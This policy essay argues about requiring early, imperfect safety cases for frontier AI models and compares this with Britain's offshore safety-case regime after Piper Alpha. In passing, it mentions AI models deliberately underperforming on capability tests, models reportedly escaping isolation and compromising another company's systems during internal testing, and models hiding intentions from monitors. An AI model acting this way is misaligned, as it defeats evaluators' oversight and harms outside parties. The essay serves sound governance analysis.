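# Requiring Imperfect AI Safety Cases Early to Build Expertise in Regulators and Developers

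## What a safety case is, and what makes an early one imperfect

A safety case is a document that argues, step by step and from evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, usually before a large decision such as opening a plant or selling a product, and someone else checks it. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by researchers at York. Other dangerous industries, such as offshore oil, railways, defence and aerospace, followed. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) link the spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led people to doubt that design rules made companies assess the safety of their systems thoroughly. They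 also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

Since about 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have wanted safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nobody yet knows how to write a fully convincing one. Some researchers argue that developers, the companies that train these models, should write them anyway, because people get better at writing and reviewing them only with practice. These early safety cases would have known gaps and would be written before there is an agreed method for writing or judging them. Whether a government should require them depends a good deal on what kind of gaps they have and what legal effect they have once submitted.

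### The four parts, in one example

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Suppose a developer wants to offer a model online to anyone with a free account, and believes the model is too weak at hacking to cause serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines how the developer could argue for that belief.

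The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. Here it would cover the model, how the developer trained it, and who can access it and how. It also needs an expiry condition, since users find ways to get better performance from a model after release. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with a margin for one year of expected gains from better prompting and software built around the model. Once those gains exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

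The objective is the claim that the developer has to establish. It can be numerical, as in the same sketch, where the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must be below one in ten million. Goemans and colleagues do not use a number for hacking because, they argue, nobody can reliably calculate such a probability from test results, and pretending to would suggest a rigour that does not exist. Their objective is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which they admit leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

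The argument connects that broad claim to something a tester can measure. Goemans and colleagues first split cyber risk into familiar and novel kinds of attack. For familiar attacks, the developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a technically literate non-expert match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that doesn't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

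Nobody can test the scenario itself, so the developer uses proxy tasks called "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The developer can then check a narrower claim, that the non-expert still does not reach the apprentice's score with the model's help. But each step towards a checkable claim depends on a further claim. The list of scenarios has to be complete enough, and the exercises have to resemble real attacks.

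The evidence is whatever supports the narrow claims and the side claims, including the test scores, trials that establish how non-experts and apprentices perform without the model, and records of how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it. Testers under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model fails, a hostile state might have better fine-tuning data than the testers had, or the model might deliberately underperform. A finished safety case would have to answer each of these doubts.

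This is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question, even without safeguards. It is the simplest kind of argument to make and the best understood, and Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on it. The argument stops holding as models improve, and for hacking it already no longer holds at the frontier. OpenAI's models reached the company's "Critical" cyber threshold in August 2026, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that escaped their isolation during internal tests and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

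For models like these, a developer needs a different argument. It can argue that its safeguards would stop the model (control) or that the model would behave well even where it could do harm (trustworthiness). Buhl and colleagues add deference, which relies on other AI systems' judgment that the model is safe. In 2024 they judged the evidence for all three far less mature than the evidence for inability. So practice on inability arguments is partly practice on a kind of case that is beginning to fail for the strongest models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, similarly said in its 2024 research programme that experience with less capable models helps but is insufficient, because many details will differ.

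### Test reports, checklists and safety frameworks

AI companies already publish a lot of safety documentation, some of which resembles a safety case but lacks an explicit argument that the system is safe. A reader can learn from a test report that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises and still not know whether that score is reassuring. Buhl and colleagues think that the reports companies publish alongside new models arguably already contain an implicit inability argument, but an implicit argument is hard to challenge. A checklist records that the developer followed certain practices, but not whether those practices made the system safe.

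A safety framework is a company's general plan for handling the risks of all its most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers every model that falls under certain Californian and European rules. A safety case covers one system in one setting. It may borrow the framework's thresholds ("we add protections once a model can do X"), but it then has to show that the model is below them and also justify them by explaining why a model below them is safe enough.

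Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI safety cases have moved far enough from relying on testing. They point out that aircraft engineers call an aircraft safe because of design decisions made over years of development, with crash-free trials as only one part of the support. Safety cases for AI have mostly been written at the end, to justify releasing a finished model in which the developer has found no serious problem. The criticism fairly describes most published drafts. Buhl and colleagues do recommend that developers start the safety case during development and keep it up to date after release, though their main example is also a decision to deploy.

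### Setting goals instead of rules

Safety cases are part of goal-based regulation, in which the law sets an outcome and the company chooses how to achieve it and shows that its approach works. Under fixed rules, by contrast, the regulator names specific measures and the company shows that it has taken them. British safety law often defines the outcome as risk "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a company may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Buhl and colleagues think goal-based regulation suits AI because the technology changes faster than rules can be amended, the expertise sits mostly in a handful of rich companies, and experts cannot yet name a set of measures that would reliably suffice. They also note that fixed rules are easier for outsiders to read and check and are enforced more consistently, and that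 a reviewer who has to use judgement can be fooled or captured. As a compromise, they propose using safety cases to identify good practice at the frontier, then turning that practice into fixed rules for later models of similar capability. Feakins and colleagues object to a related proposal to turn safety case arguments into standards, because it would remove the flexibility that justified safety cases.

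### Four kinds of imperfection

People working on AI safety cases openly acknowledge how much work remains. AISI wrote in 2024 that full safety cases for much more advanced models were not yet possible, and proposed starting with safety case sketches, drafts that show what would have to be true and what evidence is missing. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later AISI post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, says "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them "an aspirational north star we are building towards". The company nonetheless thinks that some structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and its guidelines let each senior reviewer veto a run, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Two months later,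 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

"Not yet full and correct" can mean several things, though, and they call for different repairs.

**An early safety case may lack evidence for one of its premises**, even if its reasoning is sound. Goemans and colleagues assume several side claims without support, including that they have identified every important reason why testers might underestimate a model. Good data on how much a model helps real people attack real systems are also scarce, because volunteers in a study do not have a criminal's motives or constraints. More research can in principle fill such gaps, and developers that mark them openly show researchers where to start.

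A safety case can contain **an invalid step**, where the evidence may be good but doesn't support the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues found an example in the hacking template. Its claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly, with no argument in between, on evidence that the developer will monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. All of that could be true and the claim still false, because an attack can do its damage before anyone reacts. Goemans and colleagues name this problem as a defeater and leave the answer to a fuller case. More monitoring data would not repair the step, which needs either a further argument about how quickly the developer can respond or a weaker conclusion. But a careful reader can find a fault like this without access to the model.

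A safety case can be correct about everything it covers and still omit the danger that matters because its scope is too narrow. The Hugging Face incident happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so a safety case limited to public release would not have covered it. A safety case can also count too few harms. Feakins and colleagues criticise an influential definition of catastrophe that begins at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only at that point. A narrow scope is not a fault if the developer states it plainly, but it does harm when someone takes "safe from this kind of attack by this kind of user" to mean "safe" in general.

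Someone has to decide whether even a complete, valid and broad safety case is good enough, and AI has no shared standard for that decision. In other industries, laws and technical standards set out what a company has to show. Buhl and colleagues expect experts to disagree about what counts as adequate, and to disagree more as models become more capable. Part of the difficulty is that the hacking template treats claims as either true or false, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, while confidence comes in degrees and shrinks along a chain of claims. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 per cent (0.95 to the tenth power). One reviewer might pass the case because each claim is well supported, while another might reject it because the combined probability is too low. A developer can't fix the lack of a shared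 standard alone, however much effort it puts into its safety case.

### What the law does with the document

Under an information-only duty, the developer sends its safety case to a regulator that has no power to block the model or punish a weak argument. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as an interim measure that would let officials gain experience of reviewing, with stronger powers to follow if the evidence of serious risk grows. Requiring safety cases now would then mean requiring developers to report in a particular format. All four imperfections are tolerable under this duty, as long as nobody treats the filing as clearance. But a company that faces no consequences for a poor document may put little effort into it and produce what safety engineers call paper safety, a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Officials would learn little from reading it.

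A law could go a step further and require the reviewer to read the case and state its objections, and the developer to answer them, while leaving the final decision to the developer. Nuclear regulators often do something like this by commenting on early drafts before the formal decision. From the first day, the government would need people who can spot an invalid step or an overly narrow scope. Their mistakes would do less harm than in a licensing system, because a wrong opinion would neither stop a safe model nor authorise a dangerous one. The advice could still have consequences. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators could later use a safety case to assess whether a developer was negligent, and an unanswered objection would presumably count against the developer.

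The strictest version of a safety case requirement makes acceptance, a regulator's formal decision that the case is good enough, a condition of going ahead. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, can set a hold point at which the operator of a licensed site must stop until ONR formally consents to it continuing. If regulators did this for today's most capable AI models, the central problem would be the lack of a standard for what counts as good enough. Requiring a full and correct case would amount to a moratorium, since nobody can write one, but a regulator that accepted less would be officially approving an argument it had no settled way to judge.

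Buhl and colleagues treat these two difficulties differently. They want developers to start writing safety cases now, but advise decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods are more robust. They also say that regulators may want to wait until they can tell developers clearly what they expect. However, if nobody knows how to make a sufficiently dangerous model safe, they see the lack of an adequate safety case as a reason to keep the model off the market.

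## The argument for requiring safety cases before they are good

A government could wait until researchers have a reliable method for writing safety cases, and only then require developers to use it. The trouble with waiting is that people find such methods largely by writing cases and having others attack them, so the method may never arrive unless someone starts without it. Developers meanwhile go on releasing stronger models. The case for an early requirement is that a government should accept weak documents now, so as to have competent writers and reviewers by the time mistakes cost more. It rests on seven premises:

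1. Reviewers get better at judging safety cases by reviewing real ones.
2. A legal duty to write safety cases makes developers build teams that last.
3. Drafting exposes missing evidence and so creates demand for research.
4. The skills carry over to later, more dangerous models.
5. People will not trust early safety cases more than they deserve.
6. Governments will raise the first standard.
7. No cheaper route teaches as much.

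### Where the learning would come from

Reviewing depends partly on judgement, which people learn from examples. An official can learn from a handbook to check whether testers got the best performance out of a model, but one who has read ten accounts of such testing can better recognise a half-hearted attempt. Real cases also give officials practice at reviewing under pressure from a release date and an author who wants approval. The history of nuclear power, offshore oil and medical devices provides evidence on whether reviewers do improve this way.

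A duty to produce safety cases could change companies too. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether the kind of licensing used for medicines would suit AI. They point out that regulation often obliges a firm to set up a compliance or regulatory affairs department, which produces data, files reports and acts as a translator for the agency. That makes the firm easier to observe. But they note that OpenAI and Anthropic already had staff responsible for documenting catastrophic-risk assessments, though no licensing law required it. A duty would therefore matter mostly because it makes such teams permanent. A company can dissolve a voluntary team when priorities change, but it needs some kind of team for as long as the law demands safety cases.

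A developer that has to write out each step of its argument also finds out which steps it can't support. In 2024 AISI saw researchers' wide disagreements, such as whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures, as a reason to start sketching safety cases, because others can scrutinise a published argument and often respond with new research. It wanted detailed sketches, even if some details were guesses, since holes are easier to find in a detailed argument. In the later AISI post, Buhl and colleagues list questions that nobody could yet answer, such as how to word the top-level claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument, and they are optimistic that writing sketches and templates will settle many of them. But all of this work was voluntary, so it is weaker evidence for requiring safety cases than for the value of writing them.

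People learn from safety cases only if they understand what they write and read. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood their system, but may no longer be. Time pressure reduces scrutiny, and AI-generated text can look coherent when no human understands it. Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a short statement, structured like a small safety case, arguing that they understand enough to decide and listing what they do not understand. Tests would check whether the decision-maker can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The researchers devised such tests for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but they have not yet established whether the tests are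 practical or measure understanding. If one model drafts the safety case and another summarises it for the official, the developer and the official can both comply with the law and learn almost nothing.

### What could cancel the gain

The first safety cases would mostly teach people about inability arguments, which no longer work for hacking at the frontier. AISI expected many lessons to carry over even if the details of safety methods change, although it called experience with weaker models insufficient. Judging a failed search is one skill that plausibly carries over. When testers fail to find a dangerous capability, the reviewer has to decide whether they were capable and motivated enough for the failure to count as evidence. The same question arises when testers fail to break a safeguard. Experience with inability arguments helps less in judging whether a monitoring system would catch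 a model that is hiding its intentions.

Even useful practice can do harm if people rely on the safety cases it produces. False assurance (confidence that the evidence does not justify) might lead a customer to skip its own tests or a minister to postpone a law. The premise about trust is partly a prediction about people who know that a safety case exists but will never read it.

Another risk is entrenchment, in which a weak first standard becomes hard to raise. American drug law did get stricter. A 1906 law allowed the government to remove products after sale, and a 1962 law required proof that drugs were effective. But Carpenter and Ezell find no systematic evidence that regulation generally moves in one direction.

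The last premise concerns the alternatives to a requirement. Officials could practise on invented cases, study other industries or work with developers that volunteer, as Britain has done. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work invaluable but points out that AISI is not a regulator. It adds that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. It counts the absence of safety evidence before release among ten critical gaps in British policy. A requirement would at least ensure that officials receive cases, including from developers that would rather not send any.

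### Which premises the conclusion needs

The argument depends on the claim that reviewers improve. If they don't, officials will be unable to judge later safety cases, which will cover more dangerous systems, and better writing by developers might only make bad arguments harder to spot. Lasting company teams and new research strengthen the argument, but it could hold without them. A government that mainly wanted those benefits could require the teams and fund the research directly.

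The argument also depends on carry-over, because most of the expected benefit comes later. Someone could drop carry-over by arguing that early safety cases will prevent enough harm by themselves. That would be an ordinary argument for safety regulation, and they would have to explain how documents known to be inadequate could prevent so much harm.

The premise about trust can be weakened to allow some misplaced confidence, as long as it does less harm than the reviewers' later skill prevents. The importance of governments raising the first standard depends on the legal role of the safety case. If developers only have to provide information, there is no pass mark that could stay too low, although a poor format or lazy habits could still persist. If a regulator must accept the safety case before release, every developer will learn from the first decisions how little it needs to do to pass,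 and the argument fails unless the regulator can later ask for more.

To justify requiring safety cases, a government also needs some version of the claim that less burdensome ways to build expertise would not work as well. Even if all the other premises are true, a year of exercises on invented cases might still be the better choice. The exercises could be better even if they taught less than real reviews, because they carry no risk that someone relies on the result.

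### Writing now and relying later

Buhl and colleagues accept much of this argument in their 2024 paper but do not go as far as its conclusion. They think that writing safety cases will probably be essential to improving the method, so developers should not wait for it to improve before they start. They warn that in other industries, safety cases can suffer badly from errors and confirmation bias unless a capable body reviews them. They suspect that review matters even more for AI, because its novelty and complexity leave more to the reviewer's judgement. But they don't make a capable review body a precondition. Practice would help to build one, and they suggest provisional bodies that at first mainly give advice and feedback and take on decision-making powers later. The information-only duty would give officials similar practice.

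However, Buhl and colleagues also advise decision-makers not to rely on the results yet, and say that regulators may want to delay. They think that if the problems of method and review go unaddressed, using safety cases may not be advisable at all, because the conclusions could be unreliable and biased and people could rely on them too much. But they add that standards will develop through repeated revision, so a regulator that waits for a final version will not get one.

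The paper recommends that developers write safety cases for their next generation of models and commit to not deploying future generations until a case has passed internal review. It recommends that governments encourage this, for example by securing voluntary commitments, and "consider" using safety cases to assess compliance with safety requirements. It describes that use as more appropriate if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, basic good practice exists and the regulator has the capacity to review cases. It does not call for compulsory safety cases today, except perhaps through the information-only duty, which it presents as an option.

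The two halves of the advice are compatible only if people can write and read a safety case without relying on it. That is easier inside a review body than outside. An official who knows the document is for practice can treat it that way, but a company may still truthfully tell its customers that it has filed a safety case with the government.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes to increase the government's powers in stages, but starts earlier in a model's life. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval, which regulators would refuse unless they were assured that the risks were low enough. When each stage began would depend on how capable and risky the models had become. Buhl and colleagues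 pay more attention to whether the reviewers are ready. Models could become dangerous before reviewers are ready, and a regulator might then have to decide whether to approve training runs when its staff had reviewed only a handful of cases.

### Broad principles first, detailed rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, arrive at safety cases from a different question, which is how specific the law should be. Their "principles" are much like the goals in goal-based regulation. They make three recommendations for the initial period:

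- Governments should mandate adherence to broad principles, although some requirements, such as which categories of information developers report, can already be rules.
- Regulators and independent third parties should closely oversee how developers comply. Regulators would need access to information and the power to correct bad practice. A safety case before each deployment is one tool that Schuett and colleagues say might make sense, and they also mention placing regulators permanently in developers' offices.
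- Governments should urgently build up regulatory capacity, so that officials can eventually judge safety cases without relying on outsiders.

They would apply this only to companies at the frontier, and they expect the law to become more rule-based as good practice emerges. They also state the assumptions behind the proposal:

- (A) The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, which favours an adaptable law.
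- (B) Many safety practices are still new, so it is often unclear what a rule should prescribe.
- (C) Developers are best placed to invent better practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them full access to models.
- (D) Developers' incentives differ from the public interest, since markets push them to underinvest in safety.
- (E) Regulators have limited expertise and information.
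- (F) Regulators are nonetheless better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules.
- (G) Developers can cope with legal uncertainty, being few and rich.

If any of these assumptions is contested, Schuett and colleagues say a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable. Policymakers could then specify permitted training procedures, list capabilities that models must not have, or limit the computing power used in training. American nuclear regulation began roughly this way, with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later modified in light of a more principle-based approach. This approach might suit AI if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could put them into rules, if others, such as universities, could innovate as well as developers do, and if legal certainty were a key aim. In 2024 they did not think these conditions held overall. In their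 scheme, doubts about the assumptions are a reason for firmer rules and don't support leaving developers alone until the method matures.

The most important assumption is that regulators are better at assessing safety cases than at prescribing rules. This could be true even of a regulator that does both badly. Schuett and colleagues believe that regulators have, or will soon have, some of the necessary expertise and can ask independent specialists for the rest. But if a regulator can't tell a sound safety case from a persuasive one, it doesn't help much that its rules would have been worse, particularly if the safety case's author has commercial reasons to persuade, as Schuett and colleagues also assume. They treat expertise as something regulators need in order to judge safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues add that regulators can acquire it partly by judging them.

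### An invented example

The value of practice depends on several quantities that nobody has measured for AI. A small model with made-up numbers can still show how they interact.

Suppose that each safety case contains one serious flaw, and that the chance of a reviewer spotting it after n earlier reviews is

D − (D − d)(1 − k)ⁿ

Here d is a beginner's chance of spotting the flaw, D is the best chance that practice can produce, and k is the share of the remaining gap to D that each review closes. If d = 0.3, D = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the chance rises from 0.30 to 0.36 after one review, to about 0.41 after two, and to 0.78 after 15. Over those 15 reviews, the reviewer can expect to miss about 6.3 flaws, or 42 per cent.

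Suppose that 15 equally flawed cases arrive later, about more dangerous models. If the government waited, a beginner reviews them and has a 0.30 chance of spotting each flaw. If it started early, the reviewer keeps a share t of the skill gained. With t = 0.5, the chance rises to 0.54, so the reviewer catches about 3.6 more of the 15 flaws than a beginner would.

Starting early has a cost only where the document itself makes things worse, since the government would have let the early models out anyway. Let r be the chance that an early missed flaw causes harm that would not have happened without the document, for instance because a customer saw it and dropped a precaution that would have worked. Let S be the average harm from a later missed flaw, measured against the harm from an early one. Starting early then wins if

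r < t × gain × S ÷ average early miss rate

| Invented assumptions | Flaws missed early (of 15) | Extra flaws caught later (of 15) | Starting early wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5, S = 5, D = 0.9 | 6.3 | 3.6 | always |
| t = 0.5, S = 1, D = 0.9 | 6.3 | 3.6 | r is below 0.57 |
| t = 0.25, S = 1, D = 0.9 | 6.3 | 1.8 | r is below 0.29 |
| t = 0.5, S = 1, D = 0.5 | 9.1 | 1.2 | r is below 0.13 |

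With S = 5, the limit on r is about 2.9. Since r is a probability and can't exceed 1, starting early is better however misleading the documents are. If only a quarter of the skill carries over and later flaws are no more harmful than early ones, starting early is better only when fewer than about 29 in 100 missed flaws cause extra harm. In the last row, a weak standard limits the reviewer's best possible performance to 0.5, perhaps because the official guidance doesn't cover certain kinds of flaw. The reviewer then misses more flaws early and has less skill to carry forward, both of which weaken the argument for starting early.

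S is an average over all later missed flaws, including those that do no harm. If later accidents were ten times as bad but only one missed flaw in twenty led to an accident, S would be 0.5 and the limits in the table would fall accordingly.

### What the example leaves out

The model leaves out the fact that a beginner who starts later would also learn on the job. If both reviewers keep improving at the same rate through the 15 later cases, the advantage of an early start shrinks with each case and averages about 53 per cent of its initial size. The limit of 0.57 falls to 0.30 and the limit of 0.29 to 0.15, but with S = 5 starting early is still always better. The weak standard becomes a much bigger problem if it exists only because the government started early. The practised reviewer's chance of catching a flaw would then stay below 0.5, while the late starter's could rise towards 0.9. The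 practised reviewer would catch about 6.5 of the 15 later flaws and the late starter about 8.7, so starting early would be worse even if no early document misled anyone.

The learning rate k is another weak point. Reviewers improve quickly only if they find out when they were wrong, and they learn little from a year in which a model causes no visible accident. The lack of human understanding that worries Barrett and colleagues would slow learning further. If k is 0.02 instead of 0.1 and the other values stay as in the second row of the table, the limit on r drops from 0.57 to 0.13, about as low as under the weak standard.

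The model leaves out some benefits of starting early. In the example, the reviewer catches more than half of the early flaws, but the model does not count any harm this prevents. It also excludes the company teams and research that a duty might bring about. But it leaves out the cost of the work too, and compares an early duty only with doing nothing. If exercises on invented cases could provide half of the gain, only the other half would be due to the duty, and every limit in the table would halve. The model also assumes that a reviewer who finds a flaw later can get it fixed, which an official without legal powers might not be able to do.

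Finally, the model adds up harms as if a society could recover from each one. Carpenter and Ezell see promise in learning from lighter forms of regulation, but they warn that the most severe risks may create conditions that are hard to escape once they materialise, and may call for stricter regulation from the start. The more dangerous today's AI models already are, the less reason we have to assume that S is well above 1.

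## What the first offshore safety cases taught the British regulator

The argument for early safety cases depends on reviewers getting better by reviewing. Britain tried this on a large scale between 1993 and 1995, when a regulator barely two years old began to review the first safety cases for every oil and gas installation in British waters. Officials and companies learned as they worked, under a legal deadline.

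### From the Piper Alpha fire to a deadline

On 6 July 1988, a maintenance crew removed a safety valve from a pump on Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea. The next shift did not know this and tried to start the pump, causing an explosion and a fire. The fire then burst a gas pipe from a neighbouring field. Smoke entered the accommodation block, where some of the crew had gathered, and nobody organised an evacuation. The disaster killed 167 people. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994) reports that 28 of the 61 survivors escaped from the block by climbing down ropes and hoses or jumping into the sea.

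Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published his report in November 1990. The most important of its 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Cullen thought a safety case should mainly help a company assure itself that its operations were safe, and only secondarily help it convince a regulator. The government accepted every recommendation and gave the work to a new Offshore Safety Division within the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The division started in April 1991 with about 100 staff, according to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, a 1992 paper by its chief executive, Barrell. A year later it had 226 and was aiming for about 400. The government promised to raise the offshore safety budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years.

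HSE already had some experience with safety reports, which rules from 1984 required from the owners of dangerous sites on land, but those reports only had to provide information. Offshore companies had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate. Barrell argued that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then neither accept nor reject it, and that people working offshore deserved the extra assurance of a formal decision because they were isolated and exceptionally vulnerable.

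Britain therefore chose the strictest requirement, acceptance, but delayed its effect. The regulations came into force on 31 May 1993. Companies had until 30 November 1993 to submit a case for each existing installation, and HSE then had two years to assess them all. Platforms could keep running in the meantime, but after 30 November 1995, operating one without an accepted safety case was a crime.

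### Practising on 61 exemplars

Before the regulations existed, six operators volunteered trial safety cases, which the industry called guinea pigs. Shell chose Cormorant A, which its manager thought was possibly the most complex platform in the British North Sea, reasoning that a case for it could be a model for all the others. Amerada Hess submitted a trial case for a floating production vessel in January 1992, ten months before the government made the regulations.

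By the deadline in November 1993, HSE had more than 200 real cases to assess. It agreed with the industry on 61 "exemplars" to assess first, including at least one from every operator. Companies would get early feedback for revising their other cases, and Oil & Gas Journal reported that the scheme would also give HSE practice on a range of case types. Senior managers from HSE and the industry met every two months to discuss recurring problems.

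Some of the first lessons were elementary. Cases arrived with whole sections missing or in the wrong order, and some had no approval from anyone at the company. Barrell said such carelessness may indicate how a company approached its business more widely, but he stressed the word "may".

The exemplar scheme was a sensible way to spread lessons, but it is hard to say how much it achieved. HSE's later evaluation did not compare the exemplars with later cases, or companies that had written trial cases with those that had not.

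### What companies found hard

BP had 28 installations to assess at once. *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment*, a 1992 paper by Wendes, a member of the BP team, describes an industry-wide shortage of experts. BP produced a pilot case for one platform and set up a central team that peaked at about 30 people. It later moved most of the work to the groups that ran the platforms, who were supposed to own the safety cases. It also needed four consultancies working in parallel to meet the deadlines.

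The schedule also affected the quality of the work. BP had to study evacuation and rescue at 25 installations in about eight months. The fire studies should logically have come first, but BP would have missed the deadline if it had waited for them.

The hardest technical task was quantified risk assessment, which estimates how often each kind of accident will happen and how many people it will kill. Wendes warned that risk numbers "can look very imposing, comprehensive and authoritative" while people lose sight of the assumptions behind them. BP refused to use some "black box" software because it wanted its staff to understand the hazards. Most companies hired outsiders for this part of the safety case, but many later relied on them less, partly because in-house specialists understood the company's operations and were still there to answer later questions. This supports the idea that a legal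 duty can build lasting expertise inside companies.

Shell had to write 29 safety cases, more than any other operator. Each was 300 or 400 pages long and cost £1 million to £1.5 million. While preparing them, Shell found problems that would cost an average of about £20 million per installation to fix. Much of the benefit therefore came before the regulator had read the cases.

### What assessors found wrong

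HSE could compare the work of the whole industry, which no single operator could do. Brighton, Feamley and Brearley (1995), in *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases*, drew on about 250 submissions to review how companies estimated the danger of explosions. They found several recurring faults:

- Some cases considered only large leaks, without showing that small ones were harmless. In a typical analysis, about nine leaks in ten are small.
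- For drilling rigs, analysts widely used a formula for explosions in spaces where a panel gives way and releases the pressure. The formula is valid only for panels that open below 20 millibars, but some cases applied it to walls that fail at 200 to 400 millibars.
- Early design calculations often left out small pipes and cable trays, which make explosions stronger. In one example, a model that included them predicted a pressure of 3 bar, compared with 0.5 bar from a simpler model.
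- Companies disagreed about how much pressure a platform could take. Some assumed that damage to a module began at 0.3 bar and was almost complete at 0.6, while others claimed there would be no significant damage below 1 bar.

Assessors could find the misused formula from the document alone because earlier researchers had published its limits. A reviewer of AI safety cases has far fewer published limits to check against. The disagreement between cases about damage was harder to notice, since each case might look reasonable to someone who had not read the others.

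Brighton and colleagues concluded that differences in predicted risk between platforms might be due more to the methods and data used than to differences in safety. Some operators redid their analysis after talking to HSE, and their predicted risks changed significantly.

### 225 acceptances and no refusals

By the deadline, HSE had accepted safety cases for 225 existing installations and refused none, according to an article by an HSE inspector, *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996). This could mean HSE negotiated successfully or set a low bar, and there is evidence for both.

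HSE's procedure made refusal a last resort. An assessor with a concern normally discussed it with the company first and then, if necessary, sent a formal "issue note". HSE promised not to reject a case until the company had a chance to respond. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) counts 588 serious notes by the end of March 1995. Thirteen of these concerned problems the company had to resolve before HSE would accept the case, and the other 575 concerned problems that might prevent acceptance.

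Some of the notes led to changes. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and the owner of a drilling rig agreed to add heat protection along the routes to the lifeboats. *U.K. safety cases* (Knott, 1995) reported two larger negotiations. HSE found that a riser (a pipe that carries oil or gas up from the seabed) on a 1970s platform could withstand only half the pressure it might face, and the operator had to modify it for an estimated £6 million to £8 million. On another old platform, replacing the problem equipment would have cost too much, so HSE agreed instead to new working practices, including cutting welding and other "hot work" by 80 per cent from 1991 levels and moving the crew out of the living quarters at times of high risk.

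One rig owner failed to show that the risks to people were tolerable and would not commit to upgrades. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. In practice this was close to a refusal, though it does not appear as one in the statistics.

Most notes had less effect. In a limited sample of cases, only about 10 per cent led to tangible safety improvements, while 45 per cent led the company to clarify its argument and 45 per cent ended when it supplied more information. A clearer argument can be valuable, but these figures don't show whether the companies' responses resolved the objections or merely satisfied the assessors.

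HSE also accepted many cases based on promises of further work. Baily explains that companies did not have time to finish all the necessary improvements before the deadline, and that some of the unfinished work was analysis. HSE therefore sometimes accepted an argument before it had all the supporting evidence.

The pace of acceptance is another reason to suspect that HSE's standard was low. A minister told Parliament that HSE had accepted 102 cases by 31 May 1995 (Hansard, 1995), so at least 123 of the 225 acceptances came in the last six months. Assessors may have become faster with practice, or many reviews may already have been nearly finished. But a refusal would have been more disruptive the later it came, because it could have shut down a working platform.

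HSE was most likely fairly strict about defects that an engineer could point to and more lenient about the quality of the analysis. We would need to know how many promises the companies kept to judge how well the bargain worked. In 1996 Baily still listed keeping those promises among the challenges ahead. Operators were under pressure to cut costs and were reconsidering some of the measures they had promised, and HSE had to assess complex technical arguments for the alternatives. But it was a crime not to comply with an accepted safety case, and inspectors had already used their legal powers to enforce one commitment. A regulator without such powers would take a much bigger risk by accepting promises.

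### The 1995 evaluation

HSE published its evaluation before the deadline for accepting safety cases had passed. It combined five studies. Researchers at Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies that had to write safety cases, surveyed the same companies about costs, and collected questionnaires from 1,102 workers on their way offshore. HSE staff studied the assessment records and the risk figures in 13 safety cases. The rules applied to every installation, so there was no comparison group. Companies were also reacting to the disaster and to other new rules.

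The researchers estimated that complying with the regulations would cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range that HSE had forecast. The companies surveyed spent about 80 per cent of their compliance money on modifying installations and only about 14 per cent on preparing the safety cases. They could quantify less than £20 million in financial benefits, but all said there were considerable benefits that they could not quantify.

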